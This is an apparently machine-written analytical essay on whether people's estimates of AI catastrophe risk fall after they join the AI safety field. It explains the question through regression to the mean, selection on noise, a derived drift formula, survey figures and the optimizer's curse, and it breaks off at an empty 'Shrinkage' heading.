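# Do AI risk estimates fall after people join the AI safety field? Regression to the mean as a test of selection on noise

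## Why a field might attract people whose risk estimates are too high

People in AI safety do research and policy work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Many of them joined the field because they think AI has a serious chance of killing everyone or permanently taking control from humanity. This makes their opinions of the danger hard to interpret. If people join because they are worried, the field's members will be worried whatever the true size of the danger, and some will have joined because they happened to overestimate it.

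Regression to the mean is the tendency of a group picked for extreme measurements to come out closer to average when measured again. The ten best scorers on a school test include a few pupils who guessed well that day, so on a second test the ten will do a little worse on average, though probably still better than the rest of the class. If people join AI safety partly because their risk estimates happen to be too high, those estimates should fall, on average, after they join and learn more.

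### Risk estimates and how far groups differ

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to an AI-caused catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It is a personal judgment because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

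Risk estimates vary widely among people close to the technology. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with current and former laboratory staff, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a figure he finds absurdly high, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about one half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also reports that the interviewers admit their sample is unrepresentative, because they went through their own contacts and mostly people with something to say agreed to talk.

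In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders of the AI safety and existential-risk community estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause of extinction, so nuclear war or engineered disease may account for a few percentage points of those figures.

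Safety researchers can be compared with people who build AI but do not specialize in its dangers. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. The figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and about one in ten replied. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, they gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of them answered 25% or more, which is at or above the median estimate among safety leaders. So a high estimate does not by itself lead someone to work on AI safety.

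*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to hear about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began, with a median in the 40–60% bracket. Researchers in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having selected itself, and partly to a changed question, the use of answer brackets, and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

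Estimates depend on how the question is worded, even within one population. AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to three versions of the extinction question, and the 2023 medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the version, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Estimates depend even more on which event the question describes. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Neither number is a risk estimate in the sense used here, because the event is much milder.

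### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing such opinions, because moving from 1% to 10% is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 59%, though both are nine points. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), correct for this. An estimate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2, and 1% has −4.6. Estimates above 50% have positive log-odds, so 90% is +2.2.

Averages depend a good deal on the scale used. If one person's estimate is 1% and another's is 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, nearly all of which comes from the higher estimate. Averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 9%, because log-odds count a doubling of small odds the same as a doubling of large ones. The median safety leader's estimate of 25% has log-odds of −1.1, and the median AI researcher's estimate of 10% has log-odds of −2.2. The gap of 1.1 is a threefold difference in odds,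 from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3. For comparison, a shift from 5% to 10%, which a change of question wording could produce in 2023, is about 0.75 in log-odds.

The log-odds scale has no floor or ceiling, so answers of exactly 0% and 100% become minus and plus infinity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that AI researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. Anyone who averages log-odds must first replace each zero with a small number, perhaps one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and the average depends on that choice. The choice hardly affects medians, which is a reason to prefer them when comparing groups.

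### Three parts of an estimate

On the log-odds scale one can write any person's estimate as a sum:

estimate = population mean + lasting component + estimation noise

Suppose the residents of a river town each guess the chance that the river will flood the main street within ten years. The population mean is the average log-odds guess of the whole town. One resident guesses higher than that, partly because she has lived through a flood and is cautious by temperament. Reading about rainfall won't make her as relaxed as her neighbors, so this part of the difference is her lasting component. Her guess is also higher because she watched a documentary about a burst dam the night before and misread a chart. This part is her estimation noise, and an afternoon with the river records would remove it.

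The same division applies to AI, with the population mean taken over the whole group from which entrants (people who join the AI safety field) come, whether or not they join. A person's lasting component might come from a deep understanding of how training can go wrong, or from general gloominess about technology. It is lasting because it survives further learning, whether or not it is correct. Noise might come from reading one persuasive essay before any of the replies to it, or from getting one number wrong when multiplying five probabilities. Across the whole population the noise averages out to zero, because accidents raise estimates about as often as they lower them.

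### The selection argument

The argument assumes that people's estimates differ partly because of random noise, and that people with higher estimates are more likely to join the field. It follows that the noise does not cancel out among those who join, because upward noise makes a person more likely to join and downward noise makes them less likely to. In an invented example, the population's mean estimate is 10%, and four people in it each have an estimate made up of a lasting component plus noise of one log-odds unit up or down. Anyone whose estimate reaches 10% joins.

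| Person | Lasting component | Noise | Estimate at first | Joins? | Estimate without the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | 45% | yes | 23% |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | 10% | yes | 23% |
| Cleo | −1 | +1 | 10% | yes | 4% |
| Dan | −1 | −1 | 1.5% | no | 4% |

The noise sums to zero across all four people. Of the three who join, two have upward noise and one has downward noise, so their average noise is a third of a unit above zero. Once learning has removed the noise, the entrants' average estimate falls from about 18% to about 13% (averaging in log-odds and converting back). Ben's estimate rises, because he joined despite having downward noise. Dan's rises too, but he is outside the field, so it doesn't affect the entrants' average. Everyone in the example reasoned honestly, and the noise was the same size for all four.

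In reality, there is no strict cutoff at 10% for joining the field, and people also join for the salary or because a friend did. The argument still holds as long as a higher estimate makes joining more likely. The size of the fall depends on how much of the variation in estimates is noise. Decision analysts study a closely related effect called the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looked best tends to turn out worse than expected.

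AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies an earlier version of this argument to AI timelines, meaning predictions of when machines will reach human level. In its model, a person's view depends on their knowledge of AI and on somewhat independent factors, such as general optimism. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and even more likely to go into the part of it that aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Experts' predictions should therefore be earlier than those of random people who had become equally well informed.

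AI Impacts checked this using the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dataset, a collection of public predictions. The median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. The comparison with people outside AI pointed the same way, but the samples were small and ambiguous. The group treats such gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection bias, since other causes could explain some or all of each gap. It also limits the argument to predictions that rest on personal judgment rather than on explicit procedures that others can check. Risk estimates also rest on personal judgment, so the argument can extend to them.

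One feature of the timelines argument does not carry over neatly, because general optimism is a lasting trait. A field could attract temperamental optimists, or temperamental pessimists, who stay that way however much they learn. This selection would bias the field's estimates but would not make them fall over time. Only selection on noise produces a fall.

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, argues that the people who know most about a question are often those who were drawn to it by belief in a particular answer. This selection would occur even if everyone were perfectly rational and shared the same values and prior beliefs, because people would still come across different evidence, which the essay calls evidential luck. If they choose a field by how much they expect to gain from learning more about it, and that gain looks larger to those who accept the field's premises, the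 field will fill with people whose evidence happened to favor those premises. The essay's examples are string theory, which attracts physicists who think it promising, and the philosophy of religion, where 70% of specialists accept or lean toward theism, against 16% of all the philosophers in the same survey.

A commenter objected that Aumann's agreement theorem rules this out. The theorem holds that rational people with the same priors cannot knowingly keep disagreeing once each knows the other's probability and knows that the other knows it. The reply was that agreement would require everyone to share every belief with everyone else faster than anybody formed new ones, which seems right as a description of actual research. But the essay's argument shows only that selection occurs, and selection alone does not make an estimate too high, because a perfectly rational person would already have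 allowed for the chance of having seen a lopsided sample. Selection leads to falling estimates only if people do not fully make that allowance.

### Two replies

The gap between 10% and 25% may exist because safety researchers know more. They have spent years on arguments that other AI researchers may have met only in passing, in which case the lower figure is the less informed one. AI Impacts says that expertise is hard to exclude as an explanation of the gaps it found in timelines, and that wishful thinking and similar biases, which are unrelated to who joins the field, could also contribute. Survey gaps can't show whether safety researchers know more or were selected on noise, because both explanations predict the same gap. The explanations differ in what they predict after people join. If an entrant's high estimate comes from knowledge, it belongs to the lasting component and should stay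 roughly the same as they learn more.

The other reply is that outsiders are selected too. Professional forecasters who came to think the risk was high may have left for AI safety, leaving behind those who thought it was lower. Dan, in the example above, is one of those left behind, and his estimate is too low by accident. This is correct, but how much it matters depends on the relative sizes of the groups. Noise sums to zero over the whole population, so if one person in a hundred joins and the entrants' average noise is one unit up, the average noise of the other ninety-nine is only about a hundredth of a unit down. AI Impacts makes the same observation about timelines. Far more people stay out of AI than go into it, so selection should distort the predictions of those who go in much more than the predictions of everyone else. The reply is stronger when the comparison group is small or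 was itself selected in some other way. AI researchers, for example, chose to build the technology, and people who thought it likely to end in catastrophe may have been less willing to make that choice.

Neither reply removes the prediction. If people join AI safety partly because chance pushed their estimates up, then learning after entry should lower entrants' estimates on average, even though some individuals' estimates, like Ben's, will rise. That fall has to be measured against how the same news would have changed anyone's estimate. AI researchers' median estimate doubled between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, from 5% to 10%, while their mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. An entrant whose estimate held steady while other people's rose may therefore have come down relative to them.

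## How far estimates should fall after entry

How far entrants' estimates should fall depends on how extreme an estimate has to be before someone joins and how much of the variation in people's estimates is noise. The arithmetic for both comes from a Victorian study of height.

### Galton's heights

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of about 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Children of unusually tall or short couples differed from the average height of 68¼ inches in the same direction as their parents, but only by two-thirds as much. A couple three inches above average would typically have children about two inches above it.

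*Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (Senn, 2011) calls the effect "a point not about genetics but about statistics". Galton himself explained it by ancestry. He thought a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from its remote ancestors, who are so numerous that their average height is that of the whole population. He compared this to pouring water into wine, which always weakens the wine by the same fraction. But his own table also shows the effect running from children to parents. Men three inches above average had parents who were typically only one inch above average, and ancestry can't explain that, because parents don't inherit height from their children.

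The statistical explanation needs only an imperfect correlation between the two heights. When a man is very tall, it is usually because most of the influences on his height, from genes to childhood diet, happened to push upward. His parents and children share only some of those influences, and the ones they don't share will on average be ordinary for them. If one height is some number of standard deviations from its mean, the best guess for the other is that number times the correlation between them. Galton's two ratios, two-thirds and one-third, both follow from a correlation of about 0.47, because averaging two parents makes mid-parent heights vary less than individual heights, by a factor of about 1.4.

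People tend to supply a cause anyway. Horace Secrist's *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933) used a large collection of company data to argue that all companies were converging toward mediocrity. The statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out the same year that the pattern was regression to the mean. Kelly and Price (2005) report that prominent economists have repeated the error since.

Senn's second example is closer to the case of a field because it involves selection. He simulated two blood pressure readings for each of 1,000 people, with an average close to 90 mmHg both times and a correlation of just under 0.8 between the readings. On the first reading, 285 people had a diastolic pressure (the lower number) above 95, which Senn uses as a common but arbitrary cutoff for high blood pressure. If a clinic called back only those 285, their average would be more than 2 mmHg lower the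 second time, although nobody in the simulation had been treated. Some of the other 715 had risen above the cutoff, but the clinic would never see them. Surveys of the field likewise miss the rise in Dan's estimate in the earlier example.

Morton and Torgerson, in *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care* (2003), warn that clinicians unaware of regression to the mean will credit a treatment with improvements that are due to chance. A training course for new AI safety researchers could likewise get undeserved credit for lowering their risk estimates.

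Regression to the mean also works backward in time, as it did for the parents in Galton's data. If someone picks the ten people in the field with the highest risk estimates today and looks up their estimates from three years ago, the earlier ones will be lower on average. Because the ten were picked for being extreme now, the field will seem to have made them more extreme, even if its members as a whole have not changed.

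### The formula

Let μ be the population mean and σ the standard deviation of estimates, both in log-odds. The variance σ² is the sum of ρσ² from the lasting component and (1−ρ)σ² from estimation noise, where ρ is the reliability of the estimates. Suppose estimates are normally distributed, noise is unrelated to the lasting component, and everyone whose estimate is above an entry threshold c joins the field.

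The derivation starts with the entrants' average on the day they join. Let z = (c−μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations the threshold lies above the population mean. In a standard normal distribution, values above z average λ(z), the height of the bell curve at z divided by the area under it beyond z. The value of λ(z) is about 0.8 when z is 0, 1.5 when z is 1 and 2.4 when z is 2. Entrants therefore average μ + σλ(z), and the gap between them and the population, σλ(z), is their selection excess.

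Part of this excess is noise. Among people whose estimates are exactly two units above the population mean, some have a high lasting component and almost no noise, others have an ordinary lasting component and a lot of upward noise, and most are in between. On average, the two components contribute to the two units in proportion to their variances, so noise accounts for a share 1−ρ. This share is the same at every level of the estimate, so it also applies to the entrants' average, and their average noise is (1−ρ)σλ(z).

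Finally, suppose that learning removes a share w of the noise, where w is 0 for someone who learns nothing and 1 for someone who has corrected every accident. The entrants' average then falls by

post-entry drift = w(1−ρ)σλ(z).

This leaves out any common shift, meaning the change that the same news would produce in anyone. Such a shift could hide or exaggerate the fall.

The drift is the selection excess times the noise share times the share of noise removed. In the invented example of Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, half of the variance in their estimates was noise. The three who joined were on average two-thirds of a unit above the population mean, and they fell by half of that, a third of a unit.

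This form doesn't require the threshold if the selection excess is known. For instance, the median safety leader's estimate is 1.1 units of log-odds above the median AI researcher's. If the leaders were new entrants drawn from the AI researchers, their estimates should eventually fall from 25% to about 21% with ρ at 0.8, or to about 16% with ρ at 0.5. But the leaders aren't new, so some of the noise in their estimates has probably gone already, and the two surveys asked different questions.

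### Checking the formula

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem because they often follow up the patients who had the worst readings. The earliest epidemiology article on it that Kelly and Price list is by Davis (1976). *Regression to the mean* (2005), a review by Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson, finds that the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only a group selected on its first reading. In the formula, measurement error corresponds to 1−ρ and the selection to λ(z).

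Senn's simulated blood pressures can be used to check the formula. Their upper and lower quartiles are close to 11 mmHg apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 8.2 if the distribution is normal. That puts the limit of 95 about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The formula predicts that about 270 of the 1,000 people will be above the limit and that, with a correlation of 0.8, their average will fall by 2.0 mmHg. In Senn's simulation, 285 people were above the limit and their average fell by a little more than 2 mmHg, with a correlation just under 0.8.

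A second blood pressure reading is as noisy as the first, but with new noise, while learning is supposed to get rid of noise. But if people in AI safety swapped their old mistakes for new ones that were equally likely to go either way, their average estimate would fall by as much as if they had only got rid of the old ones. A fall in estimates therefore doesn't prove that anyone has become more accurate.

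### A worked example

Suppose the population mean is 5%, σ is 1.5 in log-odds and the entry threshold is 20%. In log-odds the mean is −2.94 and the threshold is −1.39, so z is 1.04 and about 15% of the population is above the threshold. λ(z) is 1.56, which gives a selection excess of 1.5 × 1.56 = 2.33, so the entrants' average is −0.61, or about 35%.

The table shows the entrants' average after all the noise has gone (w = 1), for this threshold and two others.

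| Entry threshold | Share of population above it | Entrants on joining | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 23% | 20% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| 20% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 64% | 55% | 47% | 23% | 5% |

If differences between people are all noise (ρ = 0), entrants' average estimate should fall back to the population mean. If a tenth of the variance is noise and people enter the field at 20%, newcomers' average should fall by about five percentage points, which would be hard to notice. If a fifth is noise, the fall is ten points.

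A higher threshold produces a larger fall, because people whose estimates exceed it are more likely to have estimates inflated by noise. With ρ at 0.8, the fall is 0.34 in log-odds when the threshold is 10% and 0.70 when it is 50%. So if AI safety used to attract only very worried people and now also attracts moderately worried ones, the estimates of earlier entrants should have fallen further than those of current entrants will.

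As in the earlier example, these percentages are averages of log-odds converted back to probabilities. Averaging the entrants' probabilities directly gives somewhat different figures. In the main example, the entrants' average probability is about 36% when they join and, with ρ at 0.8, about 28% when the noise has gone, a fall of eight points instead of ten. The two methods differ more for the whole population, where the average probability is about 10% but the average log-odds converts to 5%.

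The value of 1.5 for σ is a guess, and survey answers vary more than that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which 661 answers to one version of the extinction question had a median of 10%, a mean of 19.4% and a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. A normal distribution of log-odds with σ of about 2.1 comes close to these figures. For the version that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted, which had a median of 5%, σ would have to be about 2.4. With σ at 2.1 and everything else as in the example, entrants would average 46% on joining and fall to 33% if ρ were 0.8.

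Some of the variation in survey answers is survey noise, randomness in how people answer rather than in what they believe. Someone who believes the risk is "lowish" may write 5% on Monday and 10% on Friday. People presumably change careers because of what they believe, not which number they wrote down, so the σ that matters for entry is the σ of beliefs, which is smaller than the σ of answers. If half the variance in answers were survey noise, a σ of 2.1 in answers would be a σ of about 1.5 in beliefs.

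### How fast the fall should come

The speed depends on how much entrants had already thought about the subject. Suppose a person's estimate rests on m independent considerations, such as arguments, pieces of evidence and conversations, and that each comes with an error of its own. The noise in the estimate is the average of those m errors. After joining, the person takes in n more considerations, whose errors are as likely to be downward as upward. The old errors now make up only m out of m+n items in the average, so the expected noise shrinks to m/(m+n) of what it was. The share removed is

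w = n/(m+n).

Someone who joins with ten considerations loses half the noise after learning ten more, three-quarters after learning thirty more, and nine-tenths after learning ninety more. In the main example, with ρ at 0.8, entrants who began with ten considerations would average 35% on joining, 30% after learning ten more, and 28% after learning thirty more. The remaining fall to 25% would take very long.

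The estimates of people who join after reading very little should fall further and faster, because those estimates were noisier. Suppose an otherwise identical group joins with two considerations instead of ten. Averaging over only two errors makes the variance of their noise five times as large, which lowers their ρ from 0.8 to about 0.44. Their average estimate on joining is about 44%. Ten more considerations bring it down to about 18%, while the better-read group's average fell only from 35% to 30%.

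It is a strong assumption that the errors in a newcomer's reading are independent. Ten essays by people who all learned the subject from the same book may count for little more than one. If the essays err in the same direction, reading more of them won't remove the shared error, which then belongs in the model's lasting component. Reading lists in a small field probably overlap a lot, so the effective n may be much smaller than the number of things a newcomer reads. Newcomers may also spend most of their first year on technical work that has little to do with how likely a catastrophe is.

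### Evidence on the noise share

How far estimates should fall depends almost entirely on ρ, which is also the least well-known quantity. The obvious way to estimate ρ is to ask the same people the same question twice and see how closely their answers agree.

There seems to be no good public measurement of this kind for AI risk, but there is one for a similar question, how willing people are to take financial risks. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), a paper about the financial advice that language models give, uses two surveys that asked people this twice. In the American Survey of Consumer Finances, 3,712 people chose one of four answers in 2007 and again in 2009, and the correlation between their answers was 0.47. In a German and Swiss study with a scale from 0 to 10, the correlation in the Berlin retest group was 0.54. A third of that group changed their answers by two points or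 more, and one in six by three or more.

If ρ for AI risk were that low, entrants who joined at 35% would end up at about 14% to 16%. But ρ may differ for AI risk. Answers about AI could be less stable, because people know something about their own attitude to money, while hardly anyone can know the probability of human extinction. On the other hand, someone about to change career over AI risk has probably thought about it harder than the average household has thought about its taste for risky investments. The financial crisis between 2007 and 2009 may also have changed some people's attitudes more than others'.

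The correlation between people's repeated answers can be lower or higher than ρ. Survey noise pushes it below ρ. If half the variance in answers is survey noise, the correlation could be 0.5 even if people's underlying beliefs contained no estimation noise. Uncorrected estimation noise pushes it above ρ, because a person who has misread a chart will give the same wrong answer next month. Two answers a week apart are therefore weak evidence of how much of a belief would survive several years of learning.

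*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the forecasts that the same group of machine learning researchers gave in 2016 and 2019 for when AI would reach human level. Overall, the group's forecasts did not change significantly. They differed somewhat when the question fixed the years and asked for probabilities (p = 0.03), but not significantly when it fixed the probabilities and asked for years (p = 0.86). This result is not enough to estimate ρ, because a group's distribution can stay the same while its members change places within it, as in Senn's blood pressures. Estimating ρ would require the correlation between individuals' 2016 and 2019 answers.

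Another kind of evidence is how much answers change with the wording of the question. The most extreme case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, which included a survey of 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of unlikely events, such as 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median went from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

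In log-odds, the change from 5% to 1 in 15 million is 13.6 units, nine times the σ in the worked example. Probably few of these people had a particular probability in mind. The answer format and the list of examples had both changed, so the result can't show which mattered more. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader wondered whether the experts' high estimates might also be an artifact of asking for percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that most of the experts had well-considered views before the tournament and that superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities, so the effect was probably smaller for both groups. Other participants agreed, but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be very large and that nobody had tested it.

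Among AI researchers, wording matters less, at least when the change is mild. According to Grace and colleagues, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers gave a chance of 10% or more, depending on which version of the extinction question they saw. With σ at 2.1, that difference corresponds to a shift of about half a unit of log-odds.

Wording effects are still only indirect evidence about ρ. A new wording that lowered everyone's answer by the same amount would change μ but not ρ, because people's positions relative to one another would stay the same. ρ would fall if people responded differently to the same change, and the only way to see that is to give both versions to the same people and compare each person's answers. The "1 in X" result does make a high ρ among the general public implausible, but it's weaker evidence about the people who go on to join the field.

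Values of ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 seem reasonable to consider, although this range is closer to a guess than an estimate. In the main example, it implies an eventual fall of 5 to 21 percentage points.

### What the result depends on

The sharp threshold is the least realistic assumption and also the least important. In the example, 15% of the population is above the threshold, and far fewer than 15% of AI researchers or students go to work on AI safety. But if only one in a hundred of the people above the threshold joins, for reasons such as where they live or whether they know someone in the field, the entrants' average is unchanged. The threshold can also be replaced with a gradual effect, in which each additional unit of log-odds doubles a person's chance of joining. With μ and σ as before, the entrants' average would be 20% and would fall to about 15% if ρ were 0.8. The fall is smaller than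 with the sharp threshold because the selection is weaker, but it is still a fifth of the selection excess.

The formula assumes that people join because of their overall estimate, not specifically because of its lasting component. If many entrants are temperamental pessimists who would have applied whatever their current estimate was, more of the selection excess will last than the formula implies, and estimates will fall less. The fall after entry will also be smaller if changing careers takes a year, because some of the chance influences that prompted the decision will have faded before the person starts work.

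The assumption of normality matters more, because selection takes people from the upper tail, where distributions differ most. Suppose the lasting component is normal and 95% of people have almost no noise in their estimates, but the other 5% have made a serious mistake that raises theirs by three units of log-odds. σ and ρ are almost the same as in the main example, at about 1.5 and 0.8. With the threshold at 20%, about 30% of entrants would be people who made the mistake. The entrants' average would fall by 0.75 in log-odds rather than 0.47, from 39% to 23%. If instead the lasting component had the long tail and the noise were normal, very high estimates would mostly reflect people's lasting views, and the fall would be smaller than the formula implies.

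The last assumption is that noise is unrelated to the lasting component. Gloomy people may click on gloomier essays, so their noise also tends to be upward. With ρ at 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3 between the two, noise would make up 26% of the selection excess instead of 20%. Cautious people might instead check their reasoning more carefully when it produces an alarming number, which would make the correlation negative. At −0.3, noise would make up about 11% of the excess. At −0.5, the expected fall would disappear, even though every estimate still contained noise.

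## How the optimizer's curse resembles entry into a field

Decision analysts have their own version of regression to the mean. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value, such as an oil field to drill or a drug to develop, will on average get less than that estimate. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each one taken alone is neither too high nor too low on average. Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as what an analyst would calculate with unlimited time and money. A real study might cost $50,000 when finding the true value would cost millions, so its estimates contain errors.

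### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The proof takes one line. Call the option with the highest estimate the chosen option, and the one with the highest true value the best option. They are often the same, but an error can make them differ. On average over many decisions,

estimate of the chosen option ≥ estimate of the best option = true value of the best option ≥ true value of the chosen option.

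The chosen option has the highest estimate by definition, so its estimate is at least that of the best option. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased and the best option is defined by its true value, not its estimate. No option has a higher true value than the best one, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least its true value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that walks through the proof, adds that the two averages are equal only if the analyst is certain to pick the best option. Otherwise, the average disappointment is greater than zero.

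*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's simplest example. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that quotes a textbook on AI, gives a figure of about two for 30 options. The disappointment grows because having more options makes an extreme estimate more likely.

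The expected disappointment is greatest when the true values are equal, because error alone then determines which estimate is highest. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally put the expected disappointment in this case at 0.22, but *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in their simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. The disappointment shrinks as the options move apart, but more slowly than the original paper claimed. At a separation of 2 it is 0.21, not 0.05 as first reported.

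The wrong figures come from subtracting the best option's true value, instead of the chosen option's, from the winning estimate. At a separation of 2, the winning estimate averages about 2.05, which is 0.05 more than the best option's true value of 2. But the analyst picks a worse option 8% of the time, so the chosen option's true value averages about 1.84, and the disappointment is 0.21.

In the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate is still a fine decision, and only the estimate of what it will bring is too optimistic. Similarly, a person who joins AI safety with a risk estimate of 35% and later settles at 25% may still think joining was right.

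### The winner's curse

Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse, but they credit earlier writers with noticing it. Brown wrote in 1974 about companies overestimating the revenue from capital investments, and in 1984 Harrison and March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between what a decision maker expects and what happens.

Thaler (1988) traces an older, related effect in auctions to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wanted to explain why oil companies kept earning so little on offshore drilling leases. Companies bid on a tract without knowing how much oil is under it, so each makes its own estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner is usually a company that estimated too high. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) examined this claim with a mathematical model and found that it holds much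 more generally than the engineers had stated.

Thaler suggests demonstrating the winner's curse by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, because people don't like taking risks, but the winning bid will probably be above it. Similarly, the population's average estimate of AI risk might be too low while the entrants' average is too high. Both averages might also be too low, and we can't tell which is true from the selection argument alone.

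### From options to people

Replacing the options with people turns the optimizer's curse into the selection argument about AI safety.

| Choosing an option | Entering a field |
|---|---|
| An option | A person |
| The estimate of its value | The person's risk estimate |
| Its true value | The person's estimate without estimation noise |
| Having the highest estimate | Being above the entry threshold |
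| Number of options | Height of the threshold |
| Average disappointment | Post-entry drift |

Entry into a field can also select about as strongly as choosing the best of ten options. If people join when their estimate is at least one standard deviation above the population mean, entrants average 1.53 standard deviations above it. The best of ten options averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

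In the example with three equal options, all of this excess is error. If the options' true values also vary, and follow a normal distribution, only the noise share of the excess disappoints. The expected disappointment is then

(1−ρ)σe(n),

where e(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This is the drift formula with e(n) in place of λ(z) and with all of the noise removed. With the values used for AI risk earlier, a σ of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.8, choosing the best of ten gives a disappointment of 0.46 in log-odds, and the entry threshold of 20% gave a drift of 0.47.

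### Where the comparison fails

A decision analyst estimates a different quantity for each option, while everyone considering a career in AI safety estimates the same one. Entry is therefore more like an auction in which every company estimates the oil under the same tract. But the usual model of such an auction assumes that bidders' estimates differ only by error. Estimates of AI risk also differ in their lasting components, and their average may not be the true risk even without noise. A disappointed optimizer learns that the estimate was wrong, but an entrant whose estimate falls learns only that it was unstable.

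Errors that everyone shares don't add to the bias from selection. Smith and Winkler give the example of two options with equal true values, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen estimate is too high on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors are always identical, as when both estimates depend on the same wrong guess about how much oil is in a field, choosing the higher estimate adds no bias. Similarly, a mistaken argument that everybody has read raises the estimates of people who join and people who don't. It brings more people into the field, but it doesn't make entrants differ from the population they came from.

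The optimizer is disappointed when the outcome is known, after the company has drilled and measured the oil. Even in business, a single outcome is weak evidence about an estimate, because a good bet can turn out badly. Smith and Winkler's result is about the average over many decisions. With AI catastrophe there will be at most one outcome, and most possible outcomes would be weak evidence about the risk. A century without a catastrophe would be only about 1.4 times as probable if the risk had been 10% as if it had been 35%. Any fall in an entrant's estimate therefore has to come from arguments and indirect evidence, before the outcome is known.

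Finally, many people choose AI safety after comparing it with other causes, such as preventing pandemics or nuclear war. Someone who picks the cause with the highest estimated risk is subject to Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse, so their estimate for that cause will tend to be too high. A second selection follows, because of the people who rank AI highest, those who enter the field are the ones whose estimates were high enough to make them change careers.

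Suppose people compare four equally dangerous threats, and the errors in their estimates are independent and have the same standard deviation. On average, a person's highest estimate will be 1.03 standard deviations too high. Now suppose people change careers only if their highest estimate is more than one standard deviation too high. About half of them do, and their highest estimates are 1.59 standard deviations too high on average.

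But the two selections overlap. If these people had looked only at AI and applied the same threshold, the average would have been 1.53. When the bar for changing careers is high, comparing several causes first hardly adds to the error. The comparison matters more for people who were going to work on some major threat anyway and only had to decide which one, because it accounts for their full 1.03.

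### Shrinkage

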